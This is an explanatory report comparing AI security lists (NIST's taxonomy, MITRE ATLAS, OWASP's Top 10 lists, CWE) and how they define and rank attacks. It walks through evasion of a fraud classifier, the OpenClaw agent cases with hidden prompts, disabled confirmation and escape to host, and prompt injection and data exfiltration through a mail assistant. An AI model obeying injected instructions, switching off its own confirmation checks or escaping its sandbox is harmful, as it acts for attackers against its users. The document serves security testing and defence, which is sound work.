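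An invented version of the fraud classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. It gives each payment a score and refuses anything that scores 3 or more:

score = 0.5a + 0.3h + 0.4d − 0.2t

Here a is the amount in hundreds of euros, h is how many hours the payment falls outside the cardholder's usual shopping times, d is the distance from the cardholder's home in hundreds of kilometres, and t is the age of the account in years. A thief tries to spend €600 using a four-year-old account, four hours outside the usual times and 300 km from the cardholder's home. The score is 3.0 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 4.6, and the classifier rejects the payment.

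A tester who knows the full formula attacks the classifier, changing each feature by at most ε, which is set to 1. The best attack lowers the first three features by one unit each and raises the account's age by one year. The resulting score is 3.2, so the classifier passes. A second tester sets ε to 1.2 and gets the score down to 2.92, so the classifier fails. The testers get opposite results for the same model, yet both can truthfully write that they tested for input manipulation.

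Neither result says much about the thief, who cannot make the account older. Without that change, the classifier survives the second test too, at 3.16. But the thief can split the purchase into three payments of €200, each of which scores 2.6 and goes through. That changes the amount by four units, far outside either budget. The tests therefore allowed a change that no thief can make and excluded the easiest one. (A real classifier would probably also count recent payments, so splitting would carry some risk of its own.)

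The budget makes more sense for images, where much of this research began, because a person won't notice the attack if the change to a picture is small enough. Nobody compares a fraudulent payment with an original version, so there is no natural reason for the change to be small. The thief is limited instead by which features can change and how much each change costs.

Vassilev and colleagues describe several studies of network traffic, phishing pages and Android malware that found that attack methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs when the features depend on each other. In one, Pierazzi and colleagues required the altered malware to be a program that runs, not just a list of feature values that fools the model. The equivalent for the bank would be a purchase that someone could actually make with a stolen card.

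The title also omits the attacker's access. Both testers used the weights in the formula, but the thief sees only whether a payment went through. Some attacks work from such yes-or-no answers, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a model that anyone can query online, but not with a stolen card if the bank blocks it after a few refusals. The thief could instead build a substitute model and hope that payments that get past it also get past the bank's model.

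NIST's entries keep some of this information: black-box evasion has its own number, and the text discusses the constraints. No general entry could set a value for ε, because the right value depends on the system. But if a title includes none of these details, two people can't tell from it whether they ran the same test.

### Four ways to compile a list

NIST compiles its list by reviewing the research literature, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a similar approach in 2021. This method produces precise definitions and good references, but it is slow and favors the attacks that interest researchers.

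A quicker method is to start from known categories of software flaw and look for the counterpart of each in a machine-learning system. The MLSecOps Top 10 uses this method. For example, an administration page without a password becomes a model that anyone can query. The method is good at finding ordinary security mistakes around a model, but it is likely to miss attacks with no real counterpart in software. Membership inference is one such attack, since ordinary programs do not respond differently to records they have processed before.

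Experts can also write down what they consider most important. Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version of OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, and the project invites additions from the community. Its ten entries are labeled 2023, but in July 2026 the OWASP page still described the current version as a draft that changes frequently. One of the project's goals is review by industry peers. Its scope is wider than NIST's because it includes poor engineering security habits as well as attacks.

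OWASP's web Top 10 draws on test results from more than 2.8 million applications, but its machine-learning list has no comparable data behind it. Because the lists share the "OWASP Top 10" name, a buyer who sees both in a supplier's report could easily assume that the evidence is equally good. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that OWASP's separate list for language models, updated in August 2026, puts prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded incidents.

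The remaining method starts from cases, and ATLAS is the main example. MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors began it in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security training company CyberDefenders. ATLAS copies the layout of MITRE's ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way to achieve it. A case study lists the techniques in the order somebody used them.

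NIST's taxonomy does not record the order in which an attacker combines techniques. In a 2020 case, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided who got cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it got wrong, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. NIST would count this as model extraction and evasion, two classes under different goals. A tester who tried each separately could conclude that direct evasion takes too many queries and that a stolen copy does no harm by itself, and so miss the combined attack.

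### ATLAS and its maturity grades

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in the July release, has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to machine learning. The rest of the catalogue has grown quickly:

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
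| May 2026 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's launch notes (2021) and the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). For May 2026, the number of techniques comes from MITRE's data file (2026) and the other two figures come from CyberDefenders.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came through the Secure AI project, in which companies send MITRE new techniques and cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 contributors, five of them banks, and credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. The team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. New attacks now reach testers sooner, but anyone who cites ATLAS in a contract has to specify which month's release they mean.

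Since September 2025, techniques also carry a maturity grade, which records the best evidence that the technique works:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These grades are the most useful thing ATLAS adds to the older taxonomies. A bank with two weeks for testing can start with the realized techniques, which the website has let users filter for since this spring. The grades don't measure damage, and they are only a rough guide to frequency. A single incident anywhere is enough for "realized", so a technique that one gang used once has the same grade as one that criminals use every day. The grade also applies to the technique in general, so a method that has worked against chatbots may be no threat to a payment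 model.

Some of the "case studies" are demonstrations by researchers rather than criminal attacks. Vassilev and colleagues point this out for several of the evasion cases, including attacks on malware detectors and on a commercial e-mail filter. The systems were real, but CyberDefenders' description of the cases as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals" is true only in a loose sense.

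### From an incident to techniques: OpenClaw

For example, MITRE (2026) examined four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer and can take actions there without constant supervision. The cases dated from 25 January to 3 February 2026, and MITRE published its findings on 9 February. By comparison, NIST took more than three years to replace its 2019 draft.

In the first case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and could read stored passwords and run commands through them. In the second, researchers uploaded a "skill" (an add-on for the agent) containing a hidden malicious prompt. In the third, one click on a link let an attacker take over the user's computer. In the last, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that made the agent run a script and then keep following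 commands from a remote server.

To map a case, MITRE's analysts break it into steps and match each step to a technique. The one-click attack corresponds to at least three techniques in their results:

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a crafted link | User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
| The attacker changes the agent's settings, so that it no longer asks the user to confirm | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion |
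| Commands run on the computer itself, outside the closed environment meant to contain the agent | Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |

All three techniques are graded "demonstrated", and the mitigations column for each contains only a note that MITRE is still investigating. The flaw that made the attack possible also has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, because it was an ordinary mistake in particular versions of one product, OpenClaw. Its developers can fix that mistake, but the techniques stay on the list because a different agent with different flaws may still let an attacker change its settings.

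The analysts report writing seven new techniques where no existing one fitted. They call these unique to OpenClaw, which seems too narrow. One problem in their table is that the agent stores text from web pages in the same memory as the user's commands, with no record of which to trust. A mail assistant that stored incoming e-mails this way would have the same problem.

The analysts then drew all four cases as one graph and looked for recurring techniques. Direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were the most common. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes these as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. MITRE's report suggests using maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is.

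Researchers found or staged all four cases within ten days, on a product that many people in the field were looking at. The techniques that recur are the ones security researchers tried first. Criminals may well prefer the same techniques, since they are easy, but a graph of these four cases is not evidence of that. Compromise through third-party AI software, compromise through the language model that the agent relies on, and theft of data through the agent's own tools are graded "realized" in the table, but those grades are based on other incidents.

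### Do researchers study attacks that nobody uses?

List-based tests waste money if the lists come from papers and those papers describe attacks that criminals do not bother with. The best-known statement of this complaint is the title of a paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. One of their cases, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, is a commercial phishing-page detector that passes pages to human analysts when it is unsure. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples and examined them by hand. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

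In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face check that several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, held up pictures of somebody else or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors said a man in New Jersey later used various wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

The phishing study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because it covered only pages that the detector was unsure about. One of the original optimisation methods from 2013 looks for an input that the model misjudges with as much confidence as possible. If phishing gangs had used it successfully, the detector would have passed their pages and the analysts would never have seen them. Larger collections do not show that sophisticated attacks are rare either.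 Lionel Tidjon and Foutse Khomh assembled 89 attack scenarios in 2022, but took them from the research literature, ATLAS and an incident database, so demonstrations and crimes are mixed together.

Incident records also have gaps, because some attacks on machine-learning models look like ordinary crime. If a thief splits a purchase into three payments to evade a model, the bank will almost certainly record it as card fraud, and nobody will report it to MITRE. A list of AI incidents may therefore badly underrepresent the attacks that criminals use most against predictive models.

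The usual argument for listing an attack before it has victims is that testers would otherwise learn of it too late. MITRE added Modify AI Agent Configuration to ATLAS in September 2025. Four months later, a researcher took over OpenClaw by changing its settings so that it stopped asking for confirmation. A tester who had checked OpenClaw against the September list would have had a reason to try that. Attackers can read published research too. ATLAS includes a technique for searching it for the weaknesses of a type of model, but the technique is graded only "demonstrated", so the evidence comes from exercises and not from crimes.

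A second reply is that gradient attacks are meant to test the worst case, not to imitate criminals. If a classifier survives an attacker who knows everything about it, it should also survive one who knows almost nothing. This holds as long as both attackers choose from the same set of changes. The invented fraud classifier withstood a fully informed attack with a budget of 1 but still approved three payments of €200. For the same reason, a face recognition system that resists every tiny change to a photograph may still accept someone disguised with a wig.

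So the objection is right about how to test, but much less so about what belongs on the list. "Evasion" is a good entry for a bank, and its vagueness helps because the name covers wigs and split payments, which the formula does not. But testing only the version in the papers would be a mistake. A tester with limited time should try what a thief could do today with a stolen card before computing gradients.

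## Which weaknesses do the lists contain, and where do they disagree?

No problem in the table below has a full entry on all five of the main lists. Three come from OWASP. The 2023 machine-learning list covers models in general, and its entries are attacks. The list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which OWASP (2026) revised in August, covers risks. The December 2025 list for agentic applications covers agents, which are models that use tools, keep a memory between sessions and act over many steps. The other two lists are MITRE's view of AI weaknesses, a selection from CWE, and the attack classes in NIST's taxonomy.

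| Problem | OWASP machine learning (2023) | OWASP LLM (2026) | OWASP agentic (2025) | CWE's AI view | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Input Manipulation (ML01) | – | – | CWE-1039 | Evasion |
| Poisoning | Data Poisoning (ML02), Model Skewing (ML08), Model Poisoning (ML10) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | (Memory and Context Poisoning, ASI06) | – | Several classes |
| Extraction | Model Theft (ML05) | – | – | – | Model extraction |
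| Membership inference | Membership Inference (ML04) | (Sensitive Information Disclosure, LLM02) | – | – | Membership inference |
| Prompt injection | – | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | CWE-1427 | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Supply Chain Attacks (ML06) | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Agentic Supply Chain (ASI04) | (CWE-502) | Supply chain attacks |
| Excessive permissions | – | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | CWE-250, CWE-862 | – |
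| Output handling | – | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | CWE-1426, CWE-116 | – |
| Resource exhaustion | – | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | (Tool Misuse, ASI02) | – | Energy-latency attacks |
| Misinformation | – | Misinformation (LLM07) | (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, ASI09) | (CWE-1434) | (Misaligned outputs) |

A dash means that the list has no entry of its own for the problem, and brackets mark a partial match.

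The two newer OWASP lists cover poisoning and the supply chain, but they would be a poor baseline for the bank's fraud classifier because neither has an entry for evasion, the attack a thief would most likely use. The machine-learning list covers evasion but omits prompt injection, the main danger to the mail assistant. A buyer who asks a testing firm for "the OWASP AI list" could easily get the wrong one.

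Similar names sometimes refer to different problems. Output Integrity Attack is number nine in FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a summary from an open-source foundation for the finance industry. In this attack, someone tampers with a model's answer after the model gives it, for example by changing "refuse" to "approve" on the way to the payment system. In Improper Output Handling, the model itself produces something harmful, such as a database command, and the next program runs it unchecked. Similarly, poisoning on the LLM list concerns training, while Memory and Context Poisoning on the agentic list concerns what an agent stores as it works. A stranger could plant a false account number in the mail assistant's memory without touching its training data.

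The 2025 edition of the LLM list dropped model theft, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a glossary entry on the programming site Real Python. The employer who rents the mail assistant will hardly notice the omission, but the supplier, whose business depends on the model, still has good reason to test for theft.

The last two rows have less to do with classic attacks. In resource exhaustion, the attacker sends requests that are easy to make but take a lot of resources to answer. Invicti, which sells security scanners, explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because one crafted request can trigger long reasoning and many tool calls. The 2026 entry therefore recommends spending caps and limits based on tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

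Misinformation can occur without an attacker. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. NIST's taxonomy includes wrong outputs only when an adversary causes them. That seems the better rule for a security test, since otherwise there is no attacker to defend against. But an agent that acts on its own wrong answers can do as much damage as one that follows an attacker's instructions, so someone should test for these errors, even if it isn't the penetration tester.

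The LLM list covers the model as a component of a program, while the agentic list covers it as an actor. According to Invicti, OWASP first made this distinction explicit in the 2026 edition. Some agentic entries have no close counterpart elsewhere, such as insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and rogue agents. Others overlap with the LLM list. If a stranger's e-mail makes the mail assistant forward invoices, this counts as Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency on the LLM list, and as Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse on the agentic list. OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Adding up the findings from both lists would count this one attack four times.

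### The 17 weaknesses in CWE's AI view

A CWE view is a selection of entries for a particular purpose. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, numbered CWE-1448, came out with version 4.20 in April 2026 and selects 17 of the 944 weaknesses that CWE had at the time. Its intended readers include developers, teachers and customers who want to hold a supplier to minimum expectations for secure code. Four of the 17 are specific to AI:

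- CWE-1039: the product recognises complex inputs, such as images or sound, but does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it see the wrong thing.
- CWE-1426: the product does not check well enough that a generative model's output fits its security, content or privacy policy.
- CWE-1427: the product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell this data from the developer's instructions.
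- CWE-1434: the settings with which a generative model produces its output lead to too many wrong or unexpected results. One such setting is the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is.

The first of these is the entry for evasion. Its wording fits a face recognition system better than the bank's classifier, because it refers to "complex" inputs and the classifier's input is only four numbers describing a payment.

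The other 13 are general software flaws. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Kind of flaw | Entries | What could happen in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Another program treats text as a command or as code | CWE-77, 78, 79, 94, 95, 116 and 1336 | The summary of an e-mail contains a script, and the worker's browser runs it |
| The product handles files unsafely | CWE-22, 434 and 502 | The assistant saves an attachment called `../../settings` and overwrites its own settings |
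| The product has too much access or checks too little | CWE-250, 862 and 918 | The assistant follows a link in an e-mail to a private server inside the company |

The attachment is an example of path traversal (CWE-22). The two dots stand for the folder above, so the file ends up outside the folder meant for attachments. CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, is especially relevant to machine learning. Deserializing a file means turning it back into working data, and some formats for saving models let the file contain commands that run when someone loads it. Python's pickle format is one of them, and MITRE lists "pickling" as another name for the weakness. If the bank downloads part of its classifier from a public website, an attacker may be able to take over the bank's server as soon as someone loads the file, even before the model makes a prediction.

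Adding up the entries in the two groups gives a different total, 20, because three AI-specific weaknesses appear in both. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, the page for the second group, repeats them and so has 16 entries in version 4.20.

Poisoning, model extraction and membership inference, three of the five attack families introduced at the start, have no entry in the view. The full catalogue comes closer to covering them, through entries that the view omits. MITRE's report on the changes in version 5.0 lists CWE-202, exposure of sensitive information through data queries, which describes membership inference fairly well. CWE-799, improper control of interaction frequency, would fit a service that lets one customer copy the model by sending a million queries. The view also omits CWE-405, asymmetric resource consumption, which is almost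 exactly what OWASP now means by Unbounded Consumption.

Poisoning is harder to classify. CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity, does not cover the gang with the obscure merchant, because the gang's harmless payments are authentic. If there is a weakness, it is that the bank lets outsiders influence what its model learns, but a fraud classifier has to learn from customers' payments to be useful.

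The gaps remained in October. MITRE's change report for version 5.0 shows no change to the membership of the AI-specific group, which still has four entries and includes none of the 16 new weaknesses. The membership of the general group did change, but the report does not specify how. The new life-cycle phases for AI products would be useful for a poisoning entry if MITRE ever adds one.

### One e-mail as an attack, a weakness and a risk

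The AI-specific group is short partly because its compilers are not sure what belongs in it. In a note on research gaps in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, the CWE team writes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. Much of the latest research deals with attacks, or with how AI systems are designed and built. Several industry groups study the weaknesses themselves, but their work is at an early stage.

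The team is looking for flaws like SQL injection, which a reviewer can find in an application's code even if nobody attacks it. Membership inference instead exploits a difference between the model's confidence on its training data and on other data. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and no agreed point at which the difference becomes a flaw.

The CWE team doesn't think this rules out an entry. It argues that the distinction between "control" and "data" is less deep than people in AI tend to believe, because CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour. That behaviour may come from the design, code, configuration or training data. On this view, "the model's answers reveal whose records it learned from" could be a weakness like any other. This is reasonable, but somebody would still have to decide how much the answers should be allowed to reveal.

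The lists describe prompt injection in three ways. Suppose again that a stranger's e-mail makes the mail assistant forward invoices. NIST's taxonomy classifies the stranger's action, which is an attack. CWE-1427 describes a weakness in how the product combines the e-mail with the developer's instructions, and this weakness exists even if no stranger ever writes. OWASP lists the whole problem as a risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP's definition also includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A worker could therefore cause a prompt injection by accident, by pasting in an article that contains examples of it. This would fit OWASP's definition but not NIST's, because there was no adversary.

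The choice affects the test result. Suppose a tester sends the assistant fifty malicious e-mails and it ignores them all. It would pass in a report based on attacks, but a report based on weaknesses would still note that the product mixes strangers' text with its instructions and that another malicious e-mail may work.

MITRE added prompt injection to CWE in July 2024 as an example under command injection, CWE-77. That November, MITRE gave it its own entry, CWE-1427, below CWE-77 in the hierarchy. The title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", follows the pattern of the entries for SQL and command injection, which suggests that a proper way to neutralise the input exists. However, according to the description in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the record, there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions. ReversingLabs quotes Jason Soroko of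 the security company Sectigo, who calls the flaw architectural.

If Soroko is right, nearly every product that feeds outside text to a language model has this weakness, and the employer would learn nothing new from a finding of "CWE-1427: present". It would be more useful to know what the assistant can do once an injection has worked. In its 2026 list, quoted by Invicti, OWASP similarly advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

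### Is an AI system just software?

The mixture of four AI weaknesses and 13 ordinary ones reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing an AI system is. MITRE cites two works by Jonathan Spring of CISA whose titles state one position: "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception", a 2023 article with Christine Lai, and "AI Systems Are Software Systems", a talk on the programme of the 2026 VulnCon conference. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the 2020 forerunner of ATLAS, argues instead that traditional vulnerabilities belong to particular software and hardware, whereas attacks on machine learning exploit inherent limitations of the learning algorithms.

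A list based on Spring's position alone would resemble the 13 general entries in the CWE view. A tester using it would check whether the bank's server loads untrusted model files and whether a stranger can open its administration page. A list based on the position behind the Threat Matrix would start with evasion, poisoning, extraction and membership inference, as NIST's taxonomy does. Only the first list would consist mostly of flaws that a developer can patch.

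The CWE team's note supports Spring on one point. It attributes many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities to weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software, since AI products often come from code repositories that merely use AI components. The one-click attack on OpenClaw is an example. But public reports are a biased sample. They rarely include cases like the thief's split payments, whereas a researcher who finds a path traversal flaw in a product has a clear place to report it and a developer who can release a fix.

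Excessive Agency, third on OWASP's LLM list, seems to support Spring's side of the dispute only in part, because this prominent new risk only partly matches a familiar flaw. In the CWE view, "Excessive Agency" is another term for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, which means that a program runs with more rights than it needs. OWASP's entry also covers systems with more functionality or autonomy than necessary, according to SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP. For example, if the mail assistant needs the right to send e-mail to do its job but sends messages without asking the worker first, it has too much autonomy even though it has no unnecessary privileges.

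A penetration tester who works from OWASP's verification standard already looks for command injection and missing authorisation, so the 13 general entries add little beyond a reminder to look at model files. Experienced testers would gain most from entries that MITRE hasn't written. The view is more useful to a data scientist who has never had security training and may not know that loading a model can run a program.

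### New names and new numbers

Each OWASP identifier contains an entry's rank, so whenever the order changes, the numbers change too. The 2026 edition of the LLM list kept all ten categories but moved eight of them, for reasons that belong to the question of ranking. All the identifiers from LLM03 to LLM10 now mean something else:

| Identifier | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
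| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

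An employer who reads "LLM06: no findings" in the supplier's test report needs to know which year's list the testers used. In a report from spring 2026, the entry means that they found no excessive permissions in the mail assistant, whereas in one from that autumn it means that they could not run up a large bill.

Hidden Context Exposure is also a new name for an entry that the 2025 edition called System Prompt Leakage. The old name referred to an attacker getting the model to reveal its system prompt, the text in which a developer tells it how to behave. The new name covers everything the model receives that the user is not supposed to see. According to Invicti, this includes descriptions of the tools the model can call and policy documents that the system looks up. For the mail assistant, it might include a rule that messages from the payroll office must never leave the company, and the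 exact format of the command for sending mail. An attacker who can read both will write a much better malicious e-mail. Invicti reports that the entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse.

A supplier that passed the old test may fail the new one without having changed anything. For the old test, the tester asked for the system prompt in various ways. For the new one, the tester must also ask about tools and retrieved documents, and check the answers for passwords or access tokens. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers can discover the hidden text, and not to rely on it alone to control who may do what. For the payroll rule, the mail server would have to block such messages, whatever the assistant decides.

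A change in an entry's scope is harder to notice when its name stays the same. Data and Model Poisoning now also covers attacks on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. According to Invicti, Improper Output Handling fell to last place but now also includes programs that automatically load whatever a model's answer links to. For instance, an injected instruction could make the mail assistant end a summary with a link to an image, with a customer's account number hidden in the image's web address. When the worker's mail program loads the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server. A 2025 test plan for "output handling" might well omit this attack.

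In CWE, by contrast, the numbers stay the same and the names can change. In version 5.0, MITRE removed the familiar bracketed terms from the titles of several entries, including "Path Traversal" from CWE-22 and "Command Injection" from CWE-77. Someone who searches the titles for these terms may now miss the entries, but a contract that cites CWE-22 still refers to the same weakness. An entry's content can also change. According to Cisco, CWE-1039, the entry for evasion, was updated as an AI-related weakness in 2024, and MITRE's *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available* (2025) lists another major update to it in April 2025.

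### Mapping one list to another

A mapping pairs entries on one list with entries on another. If the supplier of the mail assistant has tested it against OWASP's LLM list and a customer asks about CWE, a mapping in theory makes a new test unnecessary. But somebody has to judge whether the paired entries describe the same problem, and often they overlap only in part, as Excessive Agency and CWE-250 do.

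A chain of partial matches can lead to a false conclusion even when each step is defensible. For example, Prompt Injection on the LLM list corresponds to CWE-1427, which is a kind of command injection, and command injection has well-known remedies, but those remedies do not stop prompt injection.

The largest collection of mappings is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026). It connects 51 entries from four OWASP lists with controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. A company can use it to find which of its existing controls are relevant to a risk such as Prompt Injection. It does not prove that those controls work, because a mapping records only that two texts cover the same subject.

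OWASP reorganised the LLM list's own mappings to other frameworks in 2026. The 2025 edition had links under each entry. Invicti reports that a single appendix has replaced them, with mappings to stated versions of nine frameworks. The nine include ATLAS, CWE, the agentic list and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which has the most precise definitions. Testers who want to connect an LLM entry to those definitions have to do it by hand.

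A mapping that states its versions can still go out of date. OWASP published its appendix on 3 August 2026, so it doesn't cover CWE 5.0, which came out in October, or the monthly ATLAS releases since then. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that the agentic list follows a different publication cycle from the LLM list. The agentic list's first edition appeared eight months before the LLM list changed, and it refers to LLM entries by their 2025 numbers. A reader who looks up its reference to LLM06 in the current LLM list will find Unbounded Consumption instead of Excessive Agency.

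## Who decides what ranks first, and does the order follow the evidence?

The order of OWASP's list for language models comes mainly from a vote. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement of which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of real incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight. The vote and the records produced similar rankings for some entries but very different ones for prompt injection and misinformation.

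### How OWASP combined a vote with incident records

The project, led by Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros according to Cyber Security News, gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the decision. The risks had been purely theoretical when the first list came out.

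The vote makes up three-quarters of the result and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leads said they chose this split because the list is meant to express a consensus and because a single noisy year of data could wrongly override what practitioners know. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry by a tier where belief and evidence differed widely, but not to rewrite the list.

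An example with invented figures shows how much a quarter can do. Suppose that every entry has a vote score and an incident score, both between 0 and 1:

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

The vote alone would put the entries in the order A, C, B. Adding the incident data moves B above C, but A stays first with no recorded incidents. With these weights, a lead in the vote counts three times as much as an equal lead in the incident score. An entry with the highest possible incident score would still need a vote above two-thirds to overtake A.

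The order depends on the weights, and nobody can calculate the right ones. C would stay ahead of B if the vote counted for more than 80%, and B would come first if it counted for less than about 59%. OWASP's reasons support giving the vote more weight than one year of data, but they would support 60% or 85% about as well as 75%.

The order also depends on whether the formula averages the entries' scores or their places. With the same weights applied to places, A gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 because it is first in the vote and third in the incidents. C is second in both and gets 2.0, while B gets 2.5. A lower number is better here, so the order is A, C, B, the same as in the vote alone.

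OWASP probably did not rank entries by averaging their places in the vote and the incident data. Invicti calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. If it came second in both, its average place would be 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote but no better than eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least 3.5 and it would not have ranked first.

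### What moved in 2026

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Vote and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the incidents |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote |
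| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the incidents |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 | |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | |

Unbounded Consumption climbed more than any other entry on the list, although Invicti says Excessive Agency climbed the most. The explanation for Unbounded Consumption's rise comes from Mend.io, which sells application security tools.

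Most explanations for the rise of Excessive Agency refer to the spread of agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list was created, whereas agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal by 2026. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize doubts that the entry belongs so high, arguing that a system needs enough agency to repair itself and that restricting that agency would make the system less secure. This may be a good reason not to take away an agent's permissions, but it does not show that agents with too many permissions cause less damage than the list implies.

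Improper Output Handling fell furthest, even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". That is possible, but all five entries that overtook it would have to have become more urgent, including Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, whose scope did not change. Alternatively, voters may have become less worried about output handling. Readers can't tell which from the ranking, because an entry falls whenever others rise past it, even if its own risk hasn't changed.

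It is also hard to tell how much of any change in rank is due to the new data. The 2025 order came from an older vote without incident data, so differences between the editions may reflect changes in opinion, in an entry's scope or in method. Comparing the 2026 vote alone with the final 2026 order would isolate the effect of the data. Misinformation is the clearest case, since it rose two places even though voters put it near the bottom.

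OWASP (2026) credits the edition to hundreds of AI security experts, in a project with more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, and Invicti describes the voters as people who attack and defend these systems daily. They are therefore not a random sample of people who run language models. They know far more about attacks than the average buyer, but some of them probably work for companies that sell protection against particular risks on the list. OWASP published endorsements with the list, including one from Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He said that Excessive Agency's third place "tells enterprises where to start". That advice may well be sound, and there is no sign that vendors distorted the vote, but some of the people who interpret the ranking work for companies that sell security products.

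### Why do the records contain so little prompt injection?

Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", and Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and tells its readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

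This explanation would fit almost any result. Many recorded cases of prompt injection would have been a reason to rank it first, and the low count is also taken as a reason because it is attributed to effective defences. To support the explanation, OWASP would need evidence from outside the count, such as more successful attacks on poorly defended systems than on well-defended ones.

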